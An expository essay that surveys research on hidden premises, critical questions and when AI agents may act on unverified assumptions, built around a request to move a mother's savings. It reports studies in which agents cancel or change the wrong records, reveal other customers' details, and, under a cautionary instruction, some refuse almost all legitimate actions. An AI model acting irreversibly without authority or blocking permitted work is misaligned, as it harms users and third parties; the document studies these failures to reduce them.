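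People can overlook such connections too. One tweet says that Bill Gates invested in a company that makes a monkeypox vaccine, then that he knows in advance which viruses are coming. Only two of the five votes were for a missing part. Discussing this tweet, Pastor and Oostdijk argue that readers who already hold the missing premise make the inference without noticing it, while readers who lack it see a gap and can question it.

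If that is also true of language models, they will be least likely to write down the premises they supply most automatically, which are the ones reconstruction would be most useful for. For example, a model that assumes sons act in their mothers' interests may treat the savings request as complete. This could happen whether the model fills such gaps out of charity or to save effort.

### Which premises go unstated

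A model would find missing premises more easily if it knew which kinds people tend to leave out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence from a very different setting, opinions about AI risk expressed by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models separately extracted the premises behind 1,943 conclusions and labelled each premise as stated or implicit, and a third model combined their results. They found that 76.0% of the conclusions relied on at least one implicit premise.

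Value judgments were the most likely to be implicit (42.5%), followed by definitions (39.7%) and claims about cause and effect (32.3%). Only about 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts were implicit. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers leave out values and definitions because they think them obvious or widely shared, and add that speakers may be wrong about this.

The savings request has similar gaps. The man doesn't say that the transfer would be good for his mother, which is a value judgment, or that "looking after" her finances includes moving her savings, which is a definition. The definition is easy to miss because the two people can agree on every fact and still mean different things by the phrase. An assistant that searched only for missing facts would overlook both premises.

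Users, however, may often leave facts unstated. Podcast guests state their evidence because they are trying to persuade an audience and have hours to do it. Someone who asks for a transfer usually gives no evidence, and may leave out facts such as who owns the receiving account. The method may also miss such facts, because it infers what must be true for a speaker's reasoning to be coherent, and the savings request is coherent whoever owns the account.

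Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196 without reservation. This looks far better than the agreement on the tweets, but the task was easier. The students only had to judge whether a finished reconstruction was reasonable, whereas the tweet annotators had to come up with their own. Pastor and Oostdijk saw the same difference in their own project, where validators who could see the existing annotations agreed with them more often than the annotators had agreed with one another. A person's approval of a reconstructed premise is therefore weak evidence that it was the right one.

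### One premise or several

If trained readers of the same text supply different premises, a model that has to pick one will often leave out another that a reasonable person would have chosen. Picking the most popular reading makes sense when the aim is to report what somebody meant, but less sense before a bank transfer. Most people would assume that the son is acting for his mother, but the assistant still wouldn't know which account she would want the money in.

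The October study offers one alternative, which is to preserve the disagreement instead of settling it. One of its models predicted how the five votes would split rather than a single verdict. It detected missing parts as well as the other models did, but its predicted vote share was still off by about 28 percentage points on an average tweet, compared with 32 for a similar model not trained this way. More accurate predictions of this kind could help an assistant recognise that a request has several natural readings, but they would still cover only whether readers find something missing, not what they would write.

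Listing several premises is the more obvious solution. Suppose that a single attempt at reconstruction has a probability $p$ of naming the premise that matters. With $k$ independent attempts, the probability that at least one of them names it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If $p$ is 30%, five independent attempts raise the chance of finding the premise to about 83%. Attempts by the same model aren't independent, however, and if the premise is so obvious that the model rarely states it, $p$ is close to zero and a longer list hardly helps. Using different models, as Koçak and colleagues did, should reduce this problem, although models trained on similar text may well omit the same premises.

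A long list can also have little variety. Five premises about the man's authority (a power of attorney, a joint account, a signed letter, his mother's spoken consent, a court order) all meet the same need, and none concerns the receiving account. It would be better to ask for at least one premise about the facts, one about the authority, one about the purpose and one about the link from goal to means. Pastor and Oostdijk's volunteers agreed more with one another once they had slots to fill, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

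Another way to get variety is to reverse the question. In Feng and Hunter's first experiment, the "unhelpful" steps served only as wrong answers for the test, but an assistant could use the same instruction to ask what would have to be true for the savings transfer to be a mistake, given everything the man has said. "The account belongs to somebody else" is one of the first answers to that question, even though it is missing from all three completions in the table. Reconstruction normally stops as soon as the request makes sense, and asking how the request could go wrong prompts the model to continue.

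Either way, the result is a list of premises that might be false, with no indication of which ones are. Some will be far-fetched, and others will be impossible to check in the time available. The list is useful only if the assistant also has good questions for testing each premise, which is what critical questions are meant to be.

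## Testing premises with critical questions

Step 5 of the argument relies on critical questions. Argumentation theorists have standard sets of these questions, and the right ones depend on how the speaker is reasoning. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives two arguments against wearing sunscreen as examples. If a friend says you don't need sunscreen because he went without it yesterday and was fine, you might ask whether today's weather is similar and whether your skin is like his. If he says that a Dr Smith thinks it unnecessary in May, you might ask whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care and whether other experts agree.

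Each of these arguments follows an argumentation scheme, the first from analogy and the second from expert opinion. A scheme's conclusion holds unless something defeats it, and its critical questions are ways to check for anything that might. The standard reference, *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, sets out dozens of schemes as templates, with premises, a conclusion and usually a set of critical questions.

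### Two schemes

Practical reasoning goes from a goal to a means of achieving it. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, give it five premises. In plainer words than theirs, with A for the goal and B for an action, somebody reasons as follows:

- Goal: I want to bring about A.
- Alternatives: as far as I can tell, A requires at least one of several actions.
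- Selection: of these I have chosen B, because it is acceptable or the best.
- Practicality: I know of nothing unchangeable that prevents me from doing B.
- Side effects: achieving A matters more to me than avoiding B.
- Conclusion: I should do B.

Five critical questions go with the scheme:

1. Are there other ways to achieve A?
2. Is B an acceptable option, or the best one?
3. Is it possible for this person to do B?
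4. Would B have bad side effects that ought to count?
5. Does the person have other goals that could conflict with A?

The version in the 2008 book has only two premises, the goal and the claim that the action is a means to it. An earlier paper, *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024), uses the example of a debater who wants to raise the minimum wage to make the economy fairer. The questions are much the same: whether other goals conflict with fairness, whether something else would achieve fairness more efficiently, whether the rise is feasible, and what else it would lead to.

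Argument from position to know is the scheme in the tweet about Deborah Birx, and a traveller who asks a local the way to the station relies on it too. In Walton, Reed and Macagno's book it runs roughly like this:

- The source is in a position to know about a subject that includes claim A.
- The source says that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

It has three critical questions:

1. Is the source in a position to know whether A is true?
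2. Is the source honest and reliable?
3. Did the source say that A is true?

Analyzing the savings request requires both schemes. Practical reasoning leads from some goal to the transfer, and whenever the assistant takes a fact on the man's word, it assumes that he is in a position to know it.

### The questions for the savings request

The assistant has to supply a goal before it can use the first scheme, and the charitable choice is that the man wants to keep his mother's savings safe. None of the five questions tests the goal itself, probably because people reasoning about their own affairs know what they want. An assistant handling someone else's request has to start with the question "What is this for?"

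With that goal filled in, the eight questions come out as follows.

| Critical question | In the savings request | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Other ways? | Could he phone her first, move part of the money or wait until tomorrow? | The model itself |
| Acceptable or best? | Is the account below hers? | A record: the name on the account |
| Possible? | Does his role allow a transfer of this size? | A record: the bank's list of who may act for her |
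| Side effects? | Would she lose interest or pay a penalty? | A record: the terms of her savings account |
| Conflicting goals? | Does he want the money for something else, such as a debt of his own? | Only the user |
| Position to know? | How does he know whose account it is? | Only the user |
| Honest? | Is he telling the truth? | A record, if one contradicts him |
| Did he say so? | Has he said that the account is hers? | The model itself, from the message |

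The last question is more useful when the premise is hidden than in an ordinary argument, where people rarely disagree about what somebody has just said. The man never said that the account was his mother's, so an assistant that treats him as having vouched for it has made up his testimony.

The best question to ask the honest son who has a fraudster on the phone is how he knows what he claims. Questions about his honesty and purpose won't help, because he is honest and means well. But if the assistant asks where he got the account number, he will probably say that somebody from the bank rang him, and the assistant can tell him that this is how a common fraud works. A thief would lie in reply, but asking still helps the honest son, and no one has to suspect him.

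One hidden premise, that the mother agrees, is missing from the table, and no question in either scheme covers it. Both schemes describe a single person who either reasons about his own goals or vouches for a fact. A request to an assistant divides these roles, and here the son decides, the assistant acts, and the mother bears any loss. An assistant could stretch the question about conflicting goals to include the mother's goals, but nothing in its wording would prompt that. Walton and Godden warn that critical questions are not exhaustive and that a bad argument can survive all of them. For requests that affect somebody outside the conversation, it would make sense to add a question about whether that person has agreed, which here only the mother can really answer.

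### Who has to bring the evidence

Suppose the assistant asks whose account it is, and the man replies, "Why does that matter?" Argumentation theorists disagree about whether the assistant's question alone defeats the argument behind his request. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, describe two theories. According to the "shifting burden" theory, a critical question defeats an argument until the person who made the argument gives a suitable answer. According to the "backup evidence" theory, the question defeats the argument only if the person asking can support the question with some evidence.

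Neither theory suits an assistant if it applies to every question. The first would let the assistant hold up any request indefinitely, because it can always think of another question. The second would require it to make the transfer unless it had evidence against the account, even though a competent thief would leave no such evidence.

Walton and Godden take a position in between. They agree that a critical question defeats an argument for the time being, but think that a modest answer can restore it. Someone who is asked about alternatives might say that she can't think of any and invite the questioner to suggest one. The questioner must then show that this answer isn't good enough. They also point out that people can ask the same question in two ways. Someone who asks "Whose account is this?" is only probing and needs no evidence, but someone who asks "Isn't this somebody else's account?"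 is implying an accusation and should be able to back it up.

This is sensible advice for a discussion between people who can both look for evidence. It gives an assistant a polite way to begin but little protection. If a thief answers "It's hers", he has met his burden of proof, and the assistant has gained nothing unless it can check with the bank.

Gordon and his colleagues resolve the dispute by letting the burden differ from question to question. Carneades, their formal model (which they also implemented as a computer program), turns critical questions into additional premises of the argument and sorts all premises into three types:

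| Type of premise | Before anyone questions it | After somebody questions it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds only with support | Holds only with support |
| Assumption | Holds without support | Holds only with support |
| Exception | Defeats the argument only with support | Defeats the argument only with support |

In the scheme for expert opinion, for example, the person's expertise in the field is an ordinary premise. The claim that she based her opinion on evidence is an assumption, so merely asking about it obliges her side to answer. Her unreliability is an exception, so anyone who alleges it must support the allegation. These choices follow the principle that the burden should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence. An opponent can fairly easily produce one occasion when an expert was unreliable, but the expert can hardly prove that there has never been one.

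The same principle gives reasonable results for the savings request. The man chose the receiving account, so he is better placed than the assistant to show whose it is. He can't prove that he never lies, so his dishonesty should count as an exception. The assistant could then insist on knowing whose account it is without treating him as a suspect.

It matters whether the mother's ownership of the account is an ordinary premise or an assumption, because an assumption holds until somebody questions it. In a court case the other side has every reason to question it, but in the savings request only the assistant can, and a model that tends to accommodate users will often say nothing. If ownership is an ordinary premise, the transfer needs support for it whether or not the assistant asks. Gordon and colleagues treat this choice as a matter of policy for each field, so a bank could make ownership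 an ordinary premise for large transfers to new accounts and an assumption for small ones.

The policy also has to say how much support is enough. Carneades offers three standards of proof, each stricter than the one before:

- Scintilla of evidence: at least one defensible argument supports the statement.
- Best argument: a defensible argument for it outranks every defensible argument against it.
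- Dialectical validity: there is a defensible argument for it and none against it.

Suppose the man says the account is his mother's, and the assistant accepts that he is in a position to know. His claim then meets all three standards, as long as nobody has argued against it. The standards compare the arguments for and against a statement, and none requires a particular kind of evidence. Gordon and his colleagues say other standards could be defined. An assistant that handles money would need one, such as one requiring support from a source the user doesn't control.

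Courts also separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading. In the murder trial that Gordon and colleagues use as an example, the defence has to produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution then has to persuade the jury that it wasn't self-defence. Similarly, an assistant could be required to find some sign of trouble, such as a receiving account that the mother has never paid before, before the man had to show that the account was hers. This would spare most honest users any questions, but it would miss a fraud that showed no such sign.

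An assistant can never ask every possible question. Walton and Godden say that an argument like this is settled only relative to the information available, and that questioning ends when one side can't meet its burden. They add that how hard a listener should question depends partly on whether she can withdraw her agreement later. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, which favours asking before sending the money.

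### How well models write critical questions

A bank could write questions for transfers in advance, but assistants also receive requests that nobody has planned for. For those, a model would have to write the questions itself. The evidence on whether it can do so comes mostly from political debates.

For their 2024 paper, Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked two small open models for critical questions about 21 contributions to debates. Only 28% of the 495 questions were relevant to the text and could weaken one of its arguments. Some of the rest brought in ideas that weren't in the text or attacked claims the speaker hadn't made, and others were so general that they would fit any argument.

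Their 2025 benchmark is much larger, with 4,976 questions about 220 texts. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question "useful" if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, "unhelpful" if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and "invalid" if it couldn't. Eleven models wrote three questions for each of 34 test texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 56.7% of its questions useful on average across three automatic scoring methods, and a small DeepSeek model did worst, with 41.8%. The true figures are probably a little higher, because the scoring compared each new question with ones people had labelled and counted it as a failure if nothing matched.

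In the competition described in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025), thirteen teams generated critical questions for the same 34 texts. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, in which one model wrote eight questions and another chose the best three. The first model's instructions included the relevant argumentation schemes for four of the eight questions. With GPT-4o in both roles, 67.6% of the final questions were useful, compared with 52.9% for the better of the organisers' two simple baselines. Automatic scoring alone had given the system 50.0%, behind five other teams and the better baseline. It came first only after people assessed the questions that matched nothing in the reference set.

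Choosing questions seems to be harder for models than writing them. When Favero and colleagues tested their method with small open models, 59.3% of the second model's choices were useful, compared with 55.9% of random choices. A chooser that could see the labels would have reached 93.5%, so the eight candidates nearly always included three useful ones. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found the same weakness when they asked models to label questions directly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, no model scored above 0.1 for agreement with the human labels, while the human annotators had reached 0.54 with each other.

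All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well choose better. If the weakness persists, an assistant with a five o'clock deadline could write a good list of questions about the transfer and still ask the man the wrong one.

The competition's results only partly support using schemes. Three of the top four teams used them, but two other teams tried them and left them out because the gains were too small. In Favero and colleagues' tests, 57.7% of the chosen questions were useful without schemes, 56.5% with schemes and 62.4% when the second model could choose from both sets. The improvement therefore seems to come from combining the two kinds of question. Calvo Figueras and colleagues also report that schemes tended to make questions more repetitive, and that the team that relied on them most did poorly with practical reasoning and expert opinion. Those are the competition's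 closest schemes to the two needed for the savings request.

The 2024 comparison suggests why a mixture works. Of the valid questions that came from Walton's templates, 18% were about possible exceptions and 11% about the source of a claim. Each kind made up only about 3% of the valid questions that the models wrote unaided. Questions about what a term meant made up 16% of the models' valid questions and none of those from the templates. The savings request needs all three kinds, because the danger lies in an exception, most of the evidence is one man's word, and "look after" could mean anything from paying her bills to managing her investments. A model without the templates might ask what "look after" means but not how he knows whose account it is.

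Some of the faults in the competition would be especially troublesome with requests. In one of the hardest texts, which was very short, Hillary Clinton defended her record on a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. Requests are often just as short. In another text, the moderator Lester Holt challenged Donald Trump, and many systems took Holt's side and wrote questions for Trump instead of questioning what Holt had said. A model handling a request might similarly lose track of whose claims it should test.

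Many questions were also formulaic. Half of those from two Qwen models in the benchmark followed one of two templates, one of which was to ask what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. That template works only for claims the speaker has stated. An assistant that used it on the savings request would ask for evidence that the man looks after his mother's finances and learn nothing about the account.

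The benchmark may even reward the wrong habit for this purpose. Under its guidelines, a question is invalid if it introduces a concept the text doesn't mention. That makes sense for a debate, where such questions are often off topic. But the man doesn't mention a power of attorney or a call from the bank, and it would be useful for an assistant to ask about both.

### Checking the model's own reasoning

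Critical questions can also improve a model's answers, according to Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*. They based eight questions on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which data support a claim by way of a "warrant" that connects the two. The questions are about a plan that the model has written for solving a problem:

1. Does it start from clear premises?
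2. Do evidence or accepted facts support the premises?
3. Does it connect the premises to the conclusions logically?
4. Are those connections valid?
5. Does it avoid fallacies and other errors of logic?
6. Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
7. Does the plan fit established knowledge?
8. Is the conclusion plausible?

The model first writes a plan without answering the user, then goes through the questions. If at least seven of the eight answers are positive, it follows the plan and answers the user. Otherwise it writes a new plan and tries again. After five failed rounds the pass mark drops to five out of eight, and after ten the model uses its latest plan regardless.

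Castagna and his colleagues tried this on five models of the time with 20 reasoning problems and 20 math problems. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. With the questions, the models scored about 5% higher on average than when they answered normally or were told to think step by step. The exception was Nemotron 51B, which scored 7.3 on the reasoning problems with the questions and 7.7 with the step-by-step instruction.

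To find out whether the questions themselves were helping, the researchers had two of the models write a plan and follow it without any checks:

| Average score | Normal answer | Plan only | Plan and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning | 8.05 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron 51B, reasoning | 6.75 | 6.85 | 7.30 |
| Nemotron 51B, mathematics | 8.75 | 9.00 | 9.15 |

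The questions raised scores in all four cases, but writing a plan accounts for nearly half of the total gain. The differences are also small given that each set has only 20 problems. Llama's rise from 8.30 to 8.40 is two extra points in total, which could come from one better answer. Models now commonly reason at length before they answer, so the method may help them less than it helped models in 2024.

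More importantly for the proposal, the questions test the model's reasoning, not the user's premises. In one problem, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the model is supposed to take these prices as given and work out what follows. An assistant could reason just as carefully from "he looks after her finances and this is her account" to "make the transfer", and most of the eight answers would be positive. Only the second question might expose the gap, and only if the plan mentions the account.

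Even if the second question exposed it, the plan would still pass, because the method allows one negative answer out of eight. That tolerance is reasonable for a puzzle, where a doubtful "no" may be the model's mistake. But for the savings request, a single "no" about who owns the account should stop the transfer.

More recently, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) used Walton's schemes in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, but again to test the model's own arguments. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas without a clear right answer. For each response, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main scheme and reworded its critical questions to fit the dilemma. The model under test then answered these questions, and two judge models graded its answers. All nine models scored well above the minimum on every measure. Their most common failing was giving reasons that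 didn't adequately support the conclusion.

This is partly encouraging, since a current model could fit general questions to thousands of particular cases, as an assistant would have to do with requests. But the researchers measured how well models answered the questions, not whether they were the best ones to ask. A good defence also doesn't establish any facts. An assistant might have a sensible reply to every question about why it made the transfer and still not know whose account received the money.

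Henselmans and colleagues also compared models' reasoning before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two followed different schemes in at least 20% of dilemmas. So if an assistant explains why a request seems fine and then asks critical questions about that explanation, it may be testing a different argument from the one that led it to comply.

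### Putting the questions to a request

Researchers have proposed using critical questions on requests, or before an agent acts, but have done little testing. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) argues for such questioning with the example of a child who wants a new phone. It criticises ChatGPT for supplying one-sided arguments to help the child get it, without first asking something like "How old are you?" The paper calls its examples anecdotal.

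In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) come closer to what an agent would need. They propose that an agent should make no lasting change until it has recorded the claim behind the change, the evidence for it, what is missing and a verdict. The tests a claim must pass include critical questions. In their example, software planning a flood rescue predicts success with high confidence, although its own scores show little support for the prediction. The agent holds back the plan, requests a drone observation and then switches to another route. In the savings request, the equivalent would be to hold the transfer and look up the name on the account. But the flood example is an illustration, and Chang and Chang leave the experiments to future work.

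The published tests have mostly used debates, reasoning problems and moral dilemmas. *R-Debater* (2025), a system for generating debate speeches, also has a model label the schemes in what debaters say. No published experiment seems to have had a model use a scheme's questions to test the hidden premises of a user's request. The difference between requests and debate speeches could matter, because a model can recognise a debater's scheme from the reasons given, whereas someone who asks for a transfer may give one reason or none. The model would then have to choose a scheme based on the action requested, and if it chose badly it would ask the wrong questions.

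It is also unclear whether the schemes would do better than a much simpler instruction. In the database experiment described earlier, a mild warning that the question might contain errors doubled the share of flaws that models pointed out. A fair test would compare the schemes' questions with such a warning on matched pairs of requests, one with a false hidden premise and one without. It would need to count both the flaws models found and the needless questions they asked about sound requests.

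Such a test should also record what the model does after it asks the question. In *MedRedFlag*, GPT-5 often went along with patients' false assumptions even when it was given a list of them. An assistant could likewise ask the man whose account it is and make the transfer before he replies.

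## When an agent may act on an assumption

An assistant that answers a question on a false premise can correct itself in its next message, but if it moves the mother's savings on a false premise, the money may be gone by then. Agents should therefore be more careful when they act than when they talk, but they seem to be less careful. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In one form, the model saw a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and chose whether to go ahead, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In the other, it had to carry out the task with simulated tools and could ask the user a question at any point. All ten models asked less often when they had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of its attempts.

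The two forms differed in several ways (nobody mentioned permission in the second, for example), so the cause of the drop is unclear. But the drop suggests that experiments on what models write, which make up most of the evidence so far, overstate how often models would check an assumption before acting on it.

### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for when an agent may act. It starts from the claims that an instruction $u$ relies on, written $\Pi(u)$. For "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", one such claim is that exactly one reservation fits the name. The agent's evidence, $\sigma$, is the set of all situations that could have produced what it has observed. After a search that reports two matches, $\sigma$ contains only situations with two matching reservations. In symbols, the standard is

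$$\Pi(u) \subseteq K_\sigma \cup (Q_a \cap V_a) \cup D_a$$

In words, an agent may take action $a$ only if every claim in $\Pi(u)$ meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- Seen to hold ($K_\sigma$): the claim is true in every situation that fits the evidence. For example, a search that lists all matches returns a single reservation.
- Answered ($Q_a \cap V_a$): the agent has put the claim to the user as an open question ($Q_a$), and the user has settled it in favour of the action or explicitly approved the action as it stands ($V_a$).
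- Disclosed ($D_a$): the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. It might cancel one reservation and say at once that another also matches, provided that the airline would reinstate the first.

American agency law has a similar rule for human agents. An agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

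The standard does not depend on how likely a claim is to be false or how much trouble a question causes. If a search could have missed a second Sophia Silva, the agent has to ask, however rare namesakes are.

The standard also covers too little for the savings request. $\Pi(u)$ contains only what the user states or the wording presupposes, such as that the mother has savings. This keeps the list of claims short but leaves out her consent, so an agent could meet the standard without ever considering it. Reconstruction could fill this gap by adding hidden premises to $\Pi(u)$.

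The condition about answers would then let a user's answer settle questions it shouldn't. His answer should settle which of two reservations he means, because he is the best authority on that. But under the standard, it would also settle whether his mother agrees to a transfer, even though he is not the best authority on her consent.

An agent should also take care with actions that disclose information. An assistant that forwards Ana's mail can turn the forwarding off, but it can't make anyone forget what they have read. An action counts as undone only if its consequences are reversed, not just the setting that the agent changed.

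### What looking cannot settle

Suppose the search tool returns only the first match and gives no sign that there may be others. The agent then sees one reservation even if two exist. Zhao and colleagues prove that in this case any agent, however capable, is equally likely to act before asking a question whether there is one reservation or two.

This follows because an agent chooses each move based on what it has seen so far. If every available lookup returns the same results with the same probabilities in both situations, then the agent's next move also has the same probabilities in both, and so does every later move, including the final choice to act or ask.

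Often the situations look only roughly alike, perhaps because some detail of the record gives a hint. The bound is then

$$|\alpha_1(\pi) - \alpha_2(\pi)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_1^{\pi}, P_2^{\pi})$$

Here $\alpha_1(\pi)$ and $\alpha_2(\pi)$ are the probabilities that agent $\pi$ acts before asking when one record matches and when two match, respectively. $P_1^{\pi}$ and $P_2^{\pi}$ are the corresponding probability distributions over what the agent sees and does up to that point. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is 0.05, an agent that acts before asking 95% of the time when one record matches must do so at least 90% of the time when two match.

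A companion result shows that when the lookups don't distinguish the two situations, any check added to the agent reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount in both. Such a check could be a cautionary line in the agent's instructions or a second model that reviews its actions.

Reconstruction and critical questions are checks of this sort when the model asks and answers the questions itself. It can write down "exactly one reservation fits" and ask itself whether that is true, but if its tools can't show the answer, it has to treat all users alike. It either asks everyone, which needlessly bothers users who have just one reservation, or acts without asking, even for the few who have two. The bound no longer applies once the model asks the user a question, so reconstruction can still help by identifying the right question.

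### A second record, counted or listed

Most tools show more than this. To see what agents do with the extra information, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates in which an instruction names a record, like the one about Sophia Silva. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action, and its instructions described only its role. The researchers tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, with 80 runs for each agent in each condition. These are the shares of runs in which the agents acted:

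| What exists and what the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reservation, shown | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Two, only the first shown | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Two, the first shown with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Two, the first shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two, both shown | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

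The earlier agents mostly stopped when they could see both reservations, but far fewer stopped when they were shown a count of two instead. When the researchers asked separately how many reservations fitted, most agents gave the right number, but most of those agents still acted in at least a quarter of their runs.

Whether the agent acted seems to have depended on whether it opened the second reservation, which was one search away. The earlier agents acted in 8% of the runs in which they had opened it and in 74% of the others. This comparison doesn't show that looking made the difference, because careful agents may be more likely both to look and to hold back. Better evidence comes from running a single model, gpt-oss-120b, at different levels of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the share of runs in which it opened the second reservation rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which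 it acted fell from 95% to 3%. It still acted in 96% of runs when there was only one reservation, so the extra reasoning had made it more discerning, not just more reluctant to act. The newest models opened the second reservation every time a search included it in the count.

Without a count of reservations, even the newest models acted as if there were only one, as the bound predicts. A note that other reservations might match made them ask, but they asked just as readily when no others matched, acting in 4% to 13% of those runs.

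The researchers also tried adding a line to the agent's instructions telling it to act only within what the user's words authorise, and to report back and ask if a description fitted several records or a record contradicted the user. This is close to a small version of the proposal, since it specifies in advance some premises to test and what to do if they fail.

When the search counted two reservations, the line cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But only seven of the 36 agents used the line selectively, meaning they still acted in at least 80% of runs when the search listed one reservation. Sixteen acted in at most 25% of those runs, so for them the line was close to a ban on acting. When the search returned only a first match, the line could not make any agent selective, and every agent's rate of acting with one reservation stayed within 9 points of its rate with two.

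Agents also disclosed too little. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents, those that had been holding back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted at least some of the time when there were two matches, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### "It is empty" and "There is only one"

A second family of 16 templates tests the user's claims about the record the agent will change, such as "It is empty" about a folder. As the opening section described, when the folder's record showed one item, this false claim made earlier agents much less likely to delete it. The false claim "There is only one" made them more likely to cancel one of two reservations.

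The folder result is better than that comparison alone suggests, because the agents also became more willing to act when the statement was true. Among the 27 agents that reliably acted on true claims, the rate of acting on an empty folder rose from 83% to 95%. The share of runs in which they opened the contents of a non-empty folder rose from 13% to 42%. So they were treating the user's statement as something to check.

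Agents did not check more often when the user claimed there was only one reservation. The 18 agents in that comparison opened the second reservation in 24% of runs without the claim and 20% with it. One of them, GLM-4.7, opened the second reservation in 79% of runs and acted in 9% without the claim, but opened it in 5% and acted in 95% with the claim. Other agents acted less often with the claim, including Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from 81% of runs to 29%. Across all 31 agents that ran both families, the rate of acting rose by an average of 7 points, which was within the margin of error. It is therefore safer to conclude that the claim failed to make agents careful than that it reliably made them careless.

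Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check the user's claims about the record they are about to change, but believe claims about other records they can't see. The two families also differ in other ways. For example, a single item in the folder proves the user wrong, whereas with two reservations the agent may still cancel the right one by chance. The researchers did rule out the count's location as the explanation. When they moved the count from the search results onto the reservation itself, agents still acted much more often on a count than on a full list.

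The proposal should therefore not treat writing a premise down as testing it. An assistant that writes "the account below is the mother's" might then look up the account holder, or it might take its own sentence as the answer. In these experiments the user supplied the sentence, and a model may be more or less suspicious of premises it reconstructs itself. Until somebody tests that, it seems wiser to have the model write each premise as a question that names a source for the answer, such as "Whose name does the bank have for this account?"

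The newest models never acted on a false claim in either family, and when the user truthfully said there was only one reservation, they cancelled it in every run.

### Two customers with the same name

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same failure in tau-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves an online shop's customers, who are played by another model. The agent can look up an account by name and zip code, which returns the first match. In the published data no two customers share both, so the flaw never shows. For each of 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code but on a different street.

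When this other customer came first in the shop's records, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed some of that person's details in more than 90%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations. Both had always opened the second record when a search's count showed that there was one, but this lookup gave no count.

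The researchers compared four versions of the lookup. The figures below are for the 13 earlier agents, each talking to a customer who gives a street address if asked. Except for the street check, each figure is an average over conversations in which the other customer came first in the records and conversations in which the other customer came second.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
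|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match with part of the street address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns nothing until the customer's street matches (the "street check") | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With only one customer of that name, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check cost practically nothing.

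A complete list allowed agents to notice the problem, but they often read both profiles to tell the accounts apart and then repeated a stranger's details to the customer. With the house number hidden, agents instead leaked details when they asked the customer to choose. They read out both options, and in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this could happen, they named the street where the other person lived.

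If the customer is truthful and knows the street, the two zeros for the street check follow from its design, so the experiment measured only completion. The researchers didn't try the check on a customer who lies, and anybody who knows the address would pass it. They also didn't test whether an agent with the complete list would have done as well if instructed to ask for the street.

Even so, the street check is the most successful example here of testing a hidden premise, and the model didn't have to devise it. Whoever designed the lookup had worked out which premise could fail (that the name and zip code identify one person) and which detail would settle it. The question is asked only when two records match, so customers with a unique name never have to answer it. A bank could do something similar by having its transfer tool require the account holder's name and compare it with the bank's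 records. That would catch the mistake whether the honest son had mistyped the account number or believed a fraudster's claim that the new account was in his mother's name.

Which detail the agent asks for matters a great deal. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these followed an answer that couldn't have singled out the right account, and none followed an answer that did. In another version, the search results included a note that other customers might match, and under the shop's policy a name and zip code were then not enough to identify anyone. This stopped every wrong change by these two models. But the main alternative way to identify a customer was an email address, which the simulated customers didn't know, and on tasks with only one customer the two models' completions fell from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

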